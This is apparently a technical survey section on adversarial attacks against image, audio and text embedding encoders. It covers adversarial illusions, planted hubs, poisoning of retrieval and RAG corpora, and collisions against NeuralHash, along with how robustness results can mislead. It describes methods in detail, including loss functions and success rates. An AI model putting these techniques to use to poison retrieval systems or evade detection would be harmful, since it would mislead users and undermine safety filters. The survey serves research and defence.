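*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random wrong label and altered the photograph to match that label's embedding. Before the attack, the average similarity in ImageBind was 0.09 with the wrong label and 0.29 with the right one. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, similarity with the wrong label rose to 0.57, and 93% of the photographs were classified under that label. At 16/255, the similarity was 0.96 and the success rate 100%.

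The altered images match the false label much better than real photographs match their true labels. Contrastive training helps explain this because it only requires the right pair to score higher than the wrong ones, and a similarity of 0.29 can be enough.

The attack also works on sounds, even though ImageBind was never trained on pairs of sound and text. With a budget of 0.05, all 100 altered recordings were classified as the chosen text. Because the attack changes the embedding, it affects any system that uses that embedding. When an image generator was given the embeddings of altered photographs, a classifier assigned 64% of its pictures to the attacker's label. By comparison, only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs were recognisable as the right thing.

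Illusions transferred better between closely related encoders. Those built on ImageBind always fooled a public CLIP model with a transformer design, and those built on that CLIP model always fooled ImageBind. Between AudioCLIP and a CLIP model with the older ResNet design, the success rates in the two directions were 88% and 92%. Across the two groups, they were 0% or 1%. To fool both groups, Zhang and colleagues optimised each image on both CLIP models at once. The resulting images fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP in 90%.

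This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because ImageBind's image encoder started out as CLIP's. The AudioCLIP results also come from a partially trained version that is still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version. On Titan, a closed encoder sold by Amazon, only 3% of the illusions worked directly. Using them as starting points for a Square attack, which needs only the encoder's outputs, raised the success rate to 42%. The attack took roughly 18,000 queries per image, which cost about a dollar at Amazon's prices at the time.

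Compressing images as JPEGs before encoding them reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG in their optimisation, the rates rose to 88% and 94%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) instead rebuilds each input with a generative model and combines the results of several samples, which cut success on ImageBind to nearly zero. An attacker can try to include the generative model in the optimisation too, so this defence needs to be tested against an adaptive attack.

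### Why some items are natural hubs

An illusion targets one text, whereas a hub is a near neighbour of very many queries. Some hubs arise without an attacker. To see why, split each query's embedding q into the mean of all queries, c, and a remainder r. A stored item x then scores

$$q\cdot x=c\cdot x+r\cdot x$$

The term c · x is the same for every query. The other term is usually small for unrelated queries, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03. An item slightly closer to the mean therefore has an advantage on every query, and a few such items appear in the results for many unrelated searches.

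### Turning an image into a hub

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) create this advantage deliberately. They average the embeddings of 100 random captions and use PGD to move an arbitrary image towards that average, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The GASLITE attack on text has the same target, but an attacker can get much closer to it with an image.

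They tested the hubs on 25,000 captions that each describe one of 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection. With ImageBind, one altered image ranked first for 21,136 of the captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. On average over 100 altered images, the hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions, and the share of captions with a correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%.

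The similarities explain how one image can do this. Two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219 in ImageBind. The mean of many such vectors has a length of about √0.219, or 0.47, which is also the average similarity between a caption and a vector pointing exactly at the centre. Zhang and colleagues measured that similarity as 0.454. The altered image didn't quite reach the centre, but it averaged 0.392 with the captions, while photographs averaged 0.311 with their own captions, so the altered image is typically closer to a caption than the photograph the caption describes.

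Image-to-image searches are harder to take over. The table shows the share of queries that retrieved the hub. In the last two columns, the queries are photographs of birds.

| Encoder | Captions, top 1 | Captions, top 10 | Bird photographs, top 1 | Bird photographs, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| CLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 98.9% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet | 97.6% | 99.7% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
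| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Embeddings cluster by type of input, so a photograph of a bird is much closer to other photographs than to any caption. A hub then competes with real matches that score much higher. The top-10 figures for birds are also inflated, because that collection held only 200 images and a random image would reach the top ten for about 5% of queries.

A hub takes up only one place in the results. With ImageBind, the share of relevant photographs found in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A system that uses only the first result would be badly affected, but one that passes ten images to a reader would usually still include a relevant one.

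The attacker doesn't need the exact kind of queries that users submit. Hubs built from descriptions of video clips ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, but hubs built from queries about birds ranked first for only 4.8%.

### The test on Pinecone's image search

Pinecone, a vector database company, publishes an example application that finds similar images using its own variant of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues had no access to this variant, so they built hubs using a public CLIP model and added them to the 200 bird photographs. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. A random image would reach the top five for about 2.5% of queries.

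This shows that an attacker can succeed with a good guess about the encoder, although the collection was small and the guess was close. An attack built using a closely related encoder can still fail. In the caption tests, Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three of their four encoders and tried them on the one left out. The hubs ranked first for 76% to 77% of captions when the target was ImageBind or the transformer CLIP, which are closely related. When the target was AudioCLIP or the ResNet CLIP, which are also related to each other, the hubs ranked first for at most 0.2%.

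### Why corrections for natural hubs miss some planted ones

Engineers already have methods for demoting natural hubs. Querybank normalisation, the one Zhang and colleagues tested, keeps a bank of typical queries and penalises items that are similar to many of them. For an item x, it divides the exponentiated score by a sum over the bank queries b most similar to x:

$$s'(q,x)=\frac{e^{\beta s(q,x)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta s(b,x)}}$$

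β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose β is 20, the bank holds three queries, and the system corrects every score. A universal hub scores 0.39 with the user's query and with all three bank queries, so its corrected score is 1/3. The right photograph scores 0.31 with the user's query and 0.10 with the bank queries, which gives about 22, and it wins easily. But a hub aimed only at the user's topic might score 0.39 with the query and 0.10 with the bank, which gives about 110. The correction has no effect on the order of these two, because neither resembles the bank queries.

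The experiments gave the same result. The correction reduced the universal hub's share of first places from 85.1% to 0.0%. It reduced the share only from 28.6% to 22.9% for hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word, and from 100% to 95.3% for hubs aimed at a cluster of similar captions. Zhang and colleagues appear to have tested these topic hubs on the same captions they built them from, which would make the figures too high. However, cluster hubs built from video descriptions ranked first for 91.1% of MS COCO captions on matching topics, so the attack also works on new queries.

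A bank with many queries about the attacked topic should work better. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a scanner that runs sample queries and flags items retrieved unusually often. The team planted ten topic hubs alongside 15 harmless general ones. With queries on all subjects, the harmless hubs filled the list of items to review, and none of the planted ones appeared on it. With queries restricted to the attacked topic, the scanner found all ten. The defender therefore has to scan one topic at a time, using topics narrow enough to match the attacker's.

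### Retrieval over page images

Some document systems embed a screenshot of each page instead of extracting its text. This preserves tables and charts but also lets attackers use pixel attacks on documents. Zhuang and colleagues attacked two such encoders, DSE, which represents each page with one vector, and ColPali, which uses many vectors per page and combines their matches. They took pages that were irrelevant to nearly all queries and optimised them on about 30,000 training questions. A single optimised page, added to 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots, reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen questions with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali.

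These pages had no perturbation budget, and the noise on them is easy to see. In another version, the attacker shrinks the page and changes only a blank margin around it, leaving the content readable. With a margin of 20%, the rate was still 40.0% for DSE but only 9.9% for ColPali. When the attacker targeted ten similar questions and knew them all, every attempt ranked the page first.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that page-image retrievers are notably more vulnerable than text retrievers, which is true compared with DPR and ANCE but not with Contriever. A single crafted passage reached Contriever's top 20 for about 80% of questions.

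Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, wanted one page that would both be retrieved and control the reader's answer. They minimised two losses together:

$$L=\lambda_R L_R+\lambda_G L_G$$

L_R falls as the page becomes more similar to the targeted queries and less similar to the others. L_G is smallest when a vision-language model given the page returns the attacker's chosen answer to the targeted queries and the normal answer to the rest. The budget was 8/255, and the collection held 1,000 pages. With a large CLIP model as the encoder, a page aimed at all queries ranked first for 90% to 98% of unseen queries. With ColPali and GME, two encoders built for page retrieval, it never ranked first. It reached the top five for 5% to 6% of queries with ColPali and 13% to 19% with GME.

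Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between text and image embeddings, which is wide in CLIP and small in the other two. This fits how hubs work, since a page at the centre easily outranks the right pages only when their scores are low. But ColPali probably seems robust partly because the attack was weaker. Zhuang and colleagues' page ranked first for 10.3% of questions on an earlier version of ColPali, in a collection over a thousand times larger. They set no budget, ran 3,000 steps instead of 250, and optimised only for retrieval.

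Pages optimised on one encoder and reader never reached the top five on entirely different ones. Pages made by an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better. For a single known question, they ranked first in all five trials on CLIP and GME and in three of five on ColPali. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the words written in the images, which makes the attack essentially query stuffing with images. Like query stuffing, it stopped working when the attacker targeted several questions at once.

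### Attacks on multimodal question answering

In many multimodal systems, each stored record combines an image with text, and each question comes with a picture. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, consider an attacker who can submit only images, which the system then captions. The retriever adds the image and caption embeddings. Because the attacker can't choose the caption, the attack pushes the image's similarity to the question 0.3 above the best score in the clean collection, to compensate for the caption lowering the combined score. Another loss term keeps the captioning model likely to describe the image correctly, so that the record looks harmless.

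Researchers planted three images per question among 481,782 records, and the system retrieved three records at a time. Averaged over three encoders and four reader models, accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with it and 17.2% after the attack. The planted images contained no false statements but cancelled the whole benefit of retrieval. The attack succeeded on 77.6% of the questions that the reader model could answer only with retrieval.

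The attack succeeded much more often when planted images filled all the retrieved places. In one setting, a planted image reached the top three for every question, but the attack succeeded on 22.8% of eligible questions with one planted image and 95.2% with three. The attacker also needs the weights of both the image encoder and the captioning model. When the images were tested on other encoders, only 3% of queries retrieved a planted image.

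Ju and colleagues report an average success rate of 51.6% for images shared by a whole category of questions, but this is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. For one encoder and reader, the reported success rate is 53.5%, yet accuracy rose from 41.2% to 41.5%. Either about as many wrong answers became right as right ones became wrong, or the success rate excludes many questions.

Other attacks need no gradients. *Vis-Poison* (2026) edits a detail in a relevant image so that it supports a wrong answer. In collections of 30,000 images, the retriever still returned between 57% and 88% of the edited images, and the reader gave the wrong answer in roughly 40% to 65% of cases. This is arguably not an encoder failure, since the image is still about the right subject. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) changes only the text stored with an image, so checking only the images would not detect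 the attack. Its success rates reached 91%.

### When the embedding is the decision

Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse, compares images by short codes computed from their embeddings. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and described how it works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). An encoder trained without labels turns the image into a vector z of 128 numbers. A fixed matrix B converts these into 96 numbers, y = Bz, and each becomes 1 if positive or 0 if negative. The system flags an image if its 96 bits match an entry in the database.

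Each bit records which side of a plane the embedding lies on. In two dimensions, with the plane along the diagonal, (0.8, 0.6) gives a 1 and (0.6, 0.8) gives a 0. The bits themselves have no useful gradient, but the attacker can use the numbers from which they are computed. If the target bits are written as tᵢ = 1 or −1, the attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\max(0,\,-y_i t_i)$$

which is zero once every yᵢ has the right sign. An added term keeps the image looking like the original.

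Struppek and colleagues used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the database. Their attack altered 10,000 unrelated images and gave 90.81% of them the code of a dog photograph, in about 1,200 steps on average. Some of the altered images had noticeable patches of colour, and the most altered pixel value in an image moved by about 40/255 on average. The attack could aim for whichever of the 20,580 codes was closest to the image's own, so matching one particular code would probably be harder.

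Someone could use such matches to get innocent people flagged or to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms. This requires codes from the real database, which Apple distributed only in encrypted form. However, Struppek and colleagues note that a person who has the illegal images could compute the codes. Hiding an image doesn't require the database, because changing a single bit of the image's code breaks an exact match.

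## How is an encoder's robustness measured, and what makes a result misleading?

Most tests of an encoder's robustness report only the attack success rate at k. This rate often depends as much on the size of the corpus, the number of planted items, the strength of the attack and the choice of k as on the encoder. It also doesn't measure the damage to legitimate search results or the effect on the reader model's answer. In a 2026 comparison of eight text encoders, success rates under the same attack ranged from 0% to 99.5%, but a low rate can result from either a robust encoder or a weak attack.

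### What one success rate depends on

Suppose a tester adds 10 crafted passages to a corpus of 8.8 million, or about 1.1 per million, and runs 1,000 test queries. For each query, the tester notes the best rank that any crafted passage reaches:

| Best rank of a crafted passage | Queries | Success rate, counting all ranks so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4% |
| 2 to 5 | 110 | 15% |
| 6 to 10 | 90 | 24% |
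| 11 to 20 | 130 | 37% |
| 21 to 100 | 230 | 60% |
| Below 100 | 400 | |

The same attack on the same encoder has a success rate of 4% at k = 1 and 60% at k = 100. The most useful k is the number of items the system passes to its reader.

The number of planted passages matters just as much. If each passage independently reached a share p of the queries, m passages would reach

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If passages reached queries independently, a rate of 24% with ten passages would mean that one passage reaches 2.7% of queries and that fifty (5.7 per million) would reach 75%. This is only a rough guide, because real passages are not independent. For the encoder BGE-M3, going from 10 to 50 passages raised the rate from 6.3% to 21.2% on Natural Questions, where this calculation predicts 28%, and from 0.6% to 6.1% on MS MARCO, where it predicts 3%. With more passages, the attacker can aim each one at a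 tighter cluster of queries, but several may reach the same query. Testing several numbers of passages is safer than extrapolating from one.

The poisoned share of the corpus can also mislead. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote five passages for each test query by copying the query into them. Five passages made up only 0.10% of the SciFact collection, yet at least one reached the top ten for every query on BGE-small, a compact neural encoder. That percentage counts only the passages written for one query, so the attack is very different from planting five passages for all queries together.

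They also varied how much of the query the attacker knew, using a search method that combines keywords with older, non-neural embeddings. On long SciFact claims, two random words made up about 20% of the usable query terms, and passages containing them reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. Four words raised this to 89.5%. Two words can reveal much more of the query on NFCorpus, a medical collection where they cover all the usable terms in 57.6% of queries.

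Small samples make measured success rates noisy. In the example above, the 24% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. *RAGuard* (2026) reports a success rate of 10.1% at a poisoning level of 10% but only 2.9% at 20%, and attributes this odd pattern to having 33 to 190 attackable queries per condition. With 33 queries, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

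### Rank, search quality and embedding shift

Some papers measure how far a document moves in the ranking. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the average number of places gained and the normalised rank shift:

$$\frac{\text{old rank}-\text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}}\times 100\%$$

A document that rises from 20th to 1st place shifts by 95% of its starting rank, and so does one that rises from 1,000th to 50th. If the reader receives the top ten documents, only the first attack matters. A move from 11th to 10th would also matter, although it is a gain of one place.

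Loss of search quality shows what happens to the honest documents. Recall at k is the share of relevant documents in the top-k, wherever they appear within it. The nDCG score also depends on their order. When a query has one relevant document at rank i, and i is at most 10, the formula for nDCG@10 is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

When a query has a single relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1.00 if that document ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second and 0.36 if it ranks sixth. Inserting five crafted passages above a document that used to rank first therefore cuts the score by nearly two thirds. Sung and colleagues' attack caused a similar drop on SciFact, where most claims have a single relevant document, lowering BGE-small's nDCG@10 from 0.713 to 0.269.

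Recall can fall much less than nDCG@10 under the same attack. For BM25, the keyword method, nDCG@10 on SciFact fell from 0.662 to 0.255 when the copied queries included an extra instruction, but recall fell only from 0.781 to 0.718. A reader that receives ten passages would usually still get the evidence, but one that receives three often would not.

Success rates can also stay nearly flat while the damage grows. With the combined search method on NFCorpus, raising the number of passages per query from one to five increased the success rate at 10 only from 88.9% to 91.0%, but nDCG@10 fell from 0.230 to 0.160. To show such differences, Sung and colleagues sorted the attacked queries by whether the top ten results contained relevant evidence and whether they contained a crafted passage. On SciFact, 54.7% of queries returned both, and 45.3% returned a crafted passage without evidence. The second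 figure overstates the attack's effect, because the same method failed to find evidence for 33.7% of queries before the attack.

Embedding shift, the distance or angle between an input's embedding before and after an attack, is easy to measure but hard to interpret without knowing which other embeddings are nearby. If a query is at 0 degrees, its right match at 10 degrees and a wrong item at −12 degrees, a turn of just over one degree towards the wrong item changes the result. If the wrong item is at −60 degrees instead, the query has to turn by more than 25 degrees. The same shift can therefore change the result in one corpus but not in another. Embedding shift also can't measure corpus poisoning, which leaves the embeddings of the query and the legitimate documents unchanged.

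### Retrieval, use and the wrong answer

End-to-end tests measure the reader's accuracy under attack, which is what users care about. But for a planted false statement to change an answer, the system has to retrieve it, the reader has to use it, and the answer has to become wrong as a result. The chance of all three is

$$P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{retrieved and used})$$

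An attack's end-to-end success rate doesn't isolate the encoder's robustness, because it also depends on the reader. Suppose an encoder returns crafted items for 24% of queries, the reader uses half of them, and 80% of those uses produce a wrong answer. The attack then succeeds on 9.6% of queries. An encoder that returns them for only 12% of queries, half as often, gives the same 9.6% if its reader uses them every time and the 80% error rate is unchanged.

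Papers use "attack success rate" for different stages of an attack. In *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), an attack succeeds when the retriever returns at least one crafted document. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), it succeeds when the system generates the attacker's answer. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) also measures success from the generated output, but in two ways. The first checks whether the target answer appears anywhere in the output, and the second uses GPT-4 to judge whether the output endorses that answer. Only the first counts an output that quotes a false answer in order to reject it as a success.

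A retrieval system may split documents into chunks before scoring them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, divided the score of a crafted document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. At the smallest chunk size, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 for three existing attacks and 0.81 for their own attack, which they designed to survive splitting. An attack may therefore fail in a full system because of how the system splits documents, and a better-informed attacker could fix that without finding a new weakness in the encoder.

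The later events can be tested alone. *In RAG We Trust* (Fasolino, 2026) let an ordinary retriever choose three passages, then altered them before they reached the reader by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The reader was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model.

| Passages actually altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating a planted detail | Answers that declined to commit |
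|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only questions the reader answered correctly with the original passages, while the other two columns cover all runs. With three altered passages, the reader lost most of its correct answers but rarely repeated the planted detail, probably because it often refused to answer. Use and refusal overlapped, since 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted detail also declined to commit.

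Fasolino counted the alterations actually made because the passages often contained nothing for the rules to change. When set to change numbers in all three passages, the program did so in 6% of cases. In an earlier version of the experiment, a rounding formula altered one passage even in the condition meant to have none altered, so Fasolino withdrew that baseline and the ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

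Another control shows that an attacker doesn't always need a false statement. The reader answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages and 77.6% with the retrieved ones. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it refused every question because the prompt told it to answer only from the passages. An attacker can therefore stop a reader like this from answering by filling the results with useless text. The experiment had only 37 distinct questions, and the 72.0% has a 95% interval from 51.5% to 92.0%, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for other readers.

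### Eight encoders under the same tests

In their 2026 study of encoders built from large language models, Li and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied the encoder. They tested two encoders of the older type, BGE-M3 (561 million parameters) and Contriever-ms (110 million, listed in their tables as "Contriever"). The other six have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE are general-purpose, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning.

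The white-box test used the faster version of HotFlip to craft 10 or 50 passages and measured the success rate at 20 on unseen queries. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs, along with ordinary search quality, measured as 100 times the average nDCG@10 over 13 BEIR datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages.

| Encoder | Search quality | Natural Questions, 10 / 50 passages | MS MARCO, 10 / 50 | HotpotQA, 10 / 50 |
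|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 47.3 | 78.8% / 94.8% | 49.0% / 89.3% | 94.4% / 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 50.3 | 6.3% / 21.2% | 0.6% / 6.1% | 22.7% / 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 64.9 | 1.3% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.8% / 11.0% |
| Linq | 62.2 | 4.5% / 14.8% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 15.6% / 43.8% |
| GTE | 62.8 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 52.7 | 0.8% / 3.8% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.7% |
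| DIVER | 53.5 | 10.6% / 20.7% | 5.6% / 8.4% | 3.7% / 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 48.3 | 5.4% / 11.9% | 5.4% / 10.1% | 8.7% / 24.1% |

Qwen3 and GTE did well on both robustness and search quality, so robustness did not require lower search quality here. Reasoning-oriented training had no consistent effect.

Nobody has explained GTE's zeros. GTE lets each token draw on the text both before and after it, so Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 encoder to work the same way and trained it further on MS MARCO. It did not become consistently more robust, though the training may have been too short. GTE's developers have not published its training details. Rates of exactly zero could also mean that the attack failed to optimise anything. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the crafted passages moved close to their own training queries. If they did not, the zeros would be weak evidence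 that GTE could resist a better search.

Larger Qwen3 encoders were generally harder to fool. With 50 passages on HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On Natural Questions, however, the 4-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the largest. Li and colleagues also found no significant relation between robustness and the average spectral norm of the weight matrices, which measures how much a layer can amplify a change in its input.

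In the transfer test, 50 passages crafted on each encoder were tried against every other encoder. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair on all three datasets. Attacks that use a surrogate encoder were not tested.

### Five ways to change a query

The same study also changed the queries and measured the percentage of nDCG@10 lost:

- **Misspelling** separated the encoders most clearly. On MS MARCO, Contriever-ms lost about 42%, BGE-M3 about 17%, and the three general-purpose newer encoders 6% to 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost roughly 27%.
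- **Replacing a word with a synonym** hurt every encoder, with losses of 22% to 27% on MS MARCO.
- **Paraphrasing** cost 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA.
- **Swapping two words** cost Contriever-ms only about 3% on Natural Questions, less than several of the newer encoders.
- **Removing common words** such as "the" cost 3% to 10% on MS MARCO, but BGE-M3 lost about 20.5% on Natural Questions.

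Query length probably explains part of this. MS MARCO queries average 6 words and HotpotQA questions 17.6, so changing one word removes a larger share of an MS MARCO query's information.

Some of the accuracy loss in the synonym figures comes from damaged questions, on which even a perfect encoder would lose accuracy. In one published example, a question about when an iPhone "come out" becomes one about when it "arriving out". Paraphrasing can damage questions too, as when King, a character in the game Tekken, becomes "the King of Tekken".

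### How a result can mislead

A weak attack makes any encoder look robust. In the single-topic tests described earlier, GASLITE succeeded about four times as often as the original HotFlip attack. The figures in the table above come from a HotFlip attack, so they are better read as lower limits on what an attacker with the encoder's weights could do. Gradient masking also makes image classifiers look more robust than they are.

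Testing on an unusually fragile encoder has the opposite effect. Contriever is still a common choice. It is the primary retriever in *SilentRetrieval* and the default in *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tests its attack on Contriever, ANCE and BM25. Fifty HotFlip passages reached 89.3% of MS MARCO queries on Contriever-ms and 0.3% on Qwen3-Embedding-8B. An attack that works on a Contriever model may fail on an encoder that a company would choose today, and a defence tested on Contriever may get credit for stopping an attack that the newer encoder would have resisted without it.

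Success counted on tokens can disappear when the attacker submits text, as happened to HotFlip passages in the GASLITE experiments.

A defence can look stronger than it is when tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects passages containing at least 95% of a query's terms, weighted by rarity. It stopped every passage that copied the whole query. When the attacker copied only four terms, crafted passages still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut these rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but nDCG@10 without any attack fell from 0.465 to 0.082 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.065 on NFCorpus. Testing only the full-query attack on SciFact would have made the 95% filter look completely effective, with almost no loss of retrieval quality.

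Averages can hide the topic or type of query on which an encoder fails. If an attack succeeds on 10% of queries for seven topics and on 100% for an eighth, the average is 21%, but an attacker interested in the eighth topic succeeds every time. In actual tests with 50 passages, Linq's rate was 0.7% on MS MARCO and 43.8% on HotpotQA. Ordinary search quality also varies by type of query. ReasonEmbed has a better BEIR average than BM25, but on queries asking how to do something, its estimated nDCG@10 was 0.2 out of 100, compared with 26.2 for BM25.

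### The benchmarks available in 2026

BestIR, released with the survey by Liu and colleagues, gathers existing datasets for testing search systems. For misspelled and reworded queries, it includes the 60-query DL-Typo dataset and altered versions of MS MARCO and Natural Questions. For attacks on documents, it includes ASRC, a set of 1,279 documents that people edited to change their ranking, and DARA, which has 164,000 documents for training and testing detectors of manipulated text.

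Tran and colleagues compare five benchmarks for complete retrieval-augmented systems. Three cover corpus poisoning. SafeRAG has its own dataset, another uses five question-answering datasets including Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the third, on competing attackers, uses Natural Questions and MS MARCO. EmoRAG makes small symbolic changes to queries, including queries about code. KnowShiftQA uses school textbooks that contradict what the reader model learned in training, so it tests the reader more than the encoder. All five report retrieval and answers separately, but none covers poisoned image collections.

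A benchmark for optimised attacks has to rerun the attack on each encoder, with enough computing time for the attack to work. Crafted passages rarely transfer between encoders, so a fixed set built on one encoder would make almost every other encoder look safe. Fixed sets work better for testing misspellings and copied queries, which don't depend on a particular encoder's weights.

### What a report of robustness should state

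Li and colleagues recommend testing at least one kind of misspelling, one kind of rewording and one attack on the documents, with separate results for each dataset. For a result on poisoning to be interpretable, a report also needs to state at least:

- the exact version of the encoder and how it scores similarity;
- what the attacker knows about the weights, the queries and the corpus;
- the attack, its computing budget, and whether the tester encoded the final text or image again from the submitted file;
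- the number and length of planted items, the corpus size, k, and the number of unseen test queries, with a margin of error;
- search quality before and after the attack, and the cost of any defence when there is no attack;
- the result for the worst topic as well as the average;
- separate rates for retrieval, use by the reader and wrong answers, if the test includes a reader;
- for a defence, the result of an attack designed to overcome it.

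For the example at the start, a usable result would be: "Ten 100-token passages, crafted using the encoder's weights and submitted as text to a corpus of 8.8 million, reached the top 10 for 24% of 1,000 unseen queries (margin of error 2.6 points) and for 61% of those on the worst topic."

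## Are extractors trained without labels harder to fool?

Encoders trained without labels do not seem to be harder to fool, and Contriever, the most studied one, is among the easiest. An attacker can fool Contriever by making an embedding longer, and this also works on the version trained further on labelled pairs, so the missing labels are probably not the main cause. The evidence on images is weaker because the available comparison between an encoder trained without labels and one trained with them also used different networks and training data.

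### The 2018 proposal

Zhao and colleagues planned to replace the classifier-based encoder in the first retrieval defence with an unsupervised one, because the classifier's features might be open to attack. They gave no further reasons, and Zhao and Cho did not test the idea in their longer paper.

Two reasons for the proposal seem likely. First, a classifier learns to respond differently on the two sides of a class boundary, so a small change that carries an image across the boundary can change its features a lot. An encoder trained without labels has no class boundaries to learn. Second, such an encoder has no classifier head. Zhao and Cho attacked the search by raising the error of the encoder's original classifier head, and all five of their attack methods need a classifier's loss or decision.

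Neither reason protects the search. An attacker can pick any stored image, take its embedding t, and reduce the squared distance between t and the embedding of the input x:

$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\lVert\phi(x)-t\rVert^2=J^\top\big(\phi(x)-t\big)$$

Here φ is the encoder and J holds the derivatives of each embedding value with respect to each pixel. Suppose the embedding differs from the target t by φ(x) − t = (0.2, −0.2), and raising one pixel moves the embedding by (2, 1) per unit. The gradient for that pixel is 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the attacker lowers it. The formula contains no label or head. The gradient is zero only if the embedding has already reached the target or no small change to the image brings it closer.

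The stored images also create class boundaries, even when the extractor was trained without labels. A nearest-neighbour search divides the embedding space into regions, one around each stored item, and the answer changes wherever the region of a cat picture meets that of a dog picture. An attacker who wants a classification head can train one on the extractor's embeddings of some labelled pictures.

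The encoder in Apple's NeuralHash, described earlier, was trained without labels. Gradient attacks still gave more than 90% of the altered images the same hash as an unrelated photograph.

### The same text encoder before and after labels

The 2023 HotFlip results suggest that training with labels makes an encoder harder to fool, but one of the figures is doubtful. With one crafted passage per encoder, the attack by Zhong and colleagues succeeded on 84.2% of Natural Questions queries against Contriever, which was trained without labels. It succeeded on 0.5% against Contriever-ms and 0.0% against DPR, both trained with labels. The doubtful figure is the 0.5%, because the 2025 rerun got 48.4% against Contriever-ms.

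Ben-Tov and Sharif call both Contriever models highly susceptible. Their results support this for queries on a single topic, where one GASLITE passage reached the top 10 for nearly every query on both models. The two models differ much more on arbitrary queries.

The table compares two encoders before and after training on labelled pairs. The E5 figures come from Tamber and Lin's experiments with copied queries. Success means reaching the top 20 for HotFlip, the top 10 for the other attacks on Contriever and the top five for E5, so figures are comparable only within a row.

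| Encoder | Attack | Before labels | After labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | One HotFlip passage, arbitrary questions (rerun) | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Contriever | 50 HotFlip passages, arbitrary questions (rerun) | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Contriever | One GASLITE passage, one topic | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Contriever | 100 GASLITE passages, arbitrary queries | 93.6% | 53.9% |
| Contriever | Known query pasted after a message | 96.1% | 58.8% |
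| E5 | Known query once in a random passage | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| E5 | Known query three times in a random passage | 37.5% | 46.8% |
| E5 | Known query three times in scrambled words | 72.2% | 53.4% |

The label-trained version did better in seven of the eight rows, by less than one to about 40 percentage points. Labels seem to help, but the benefit nearly disappears when the attack uses enough passages or a narrow enough target.

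Training on labelled pairs helps against copied queries, plausibly because it rewards the encoder for ranking answers highly, and a passage that only repeats the question is not an answer. Contriever instead learned by matching two spans of the same document, which often share words, so a passage that repeats the query looks like an excellent match.

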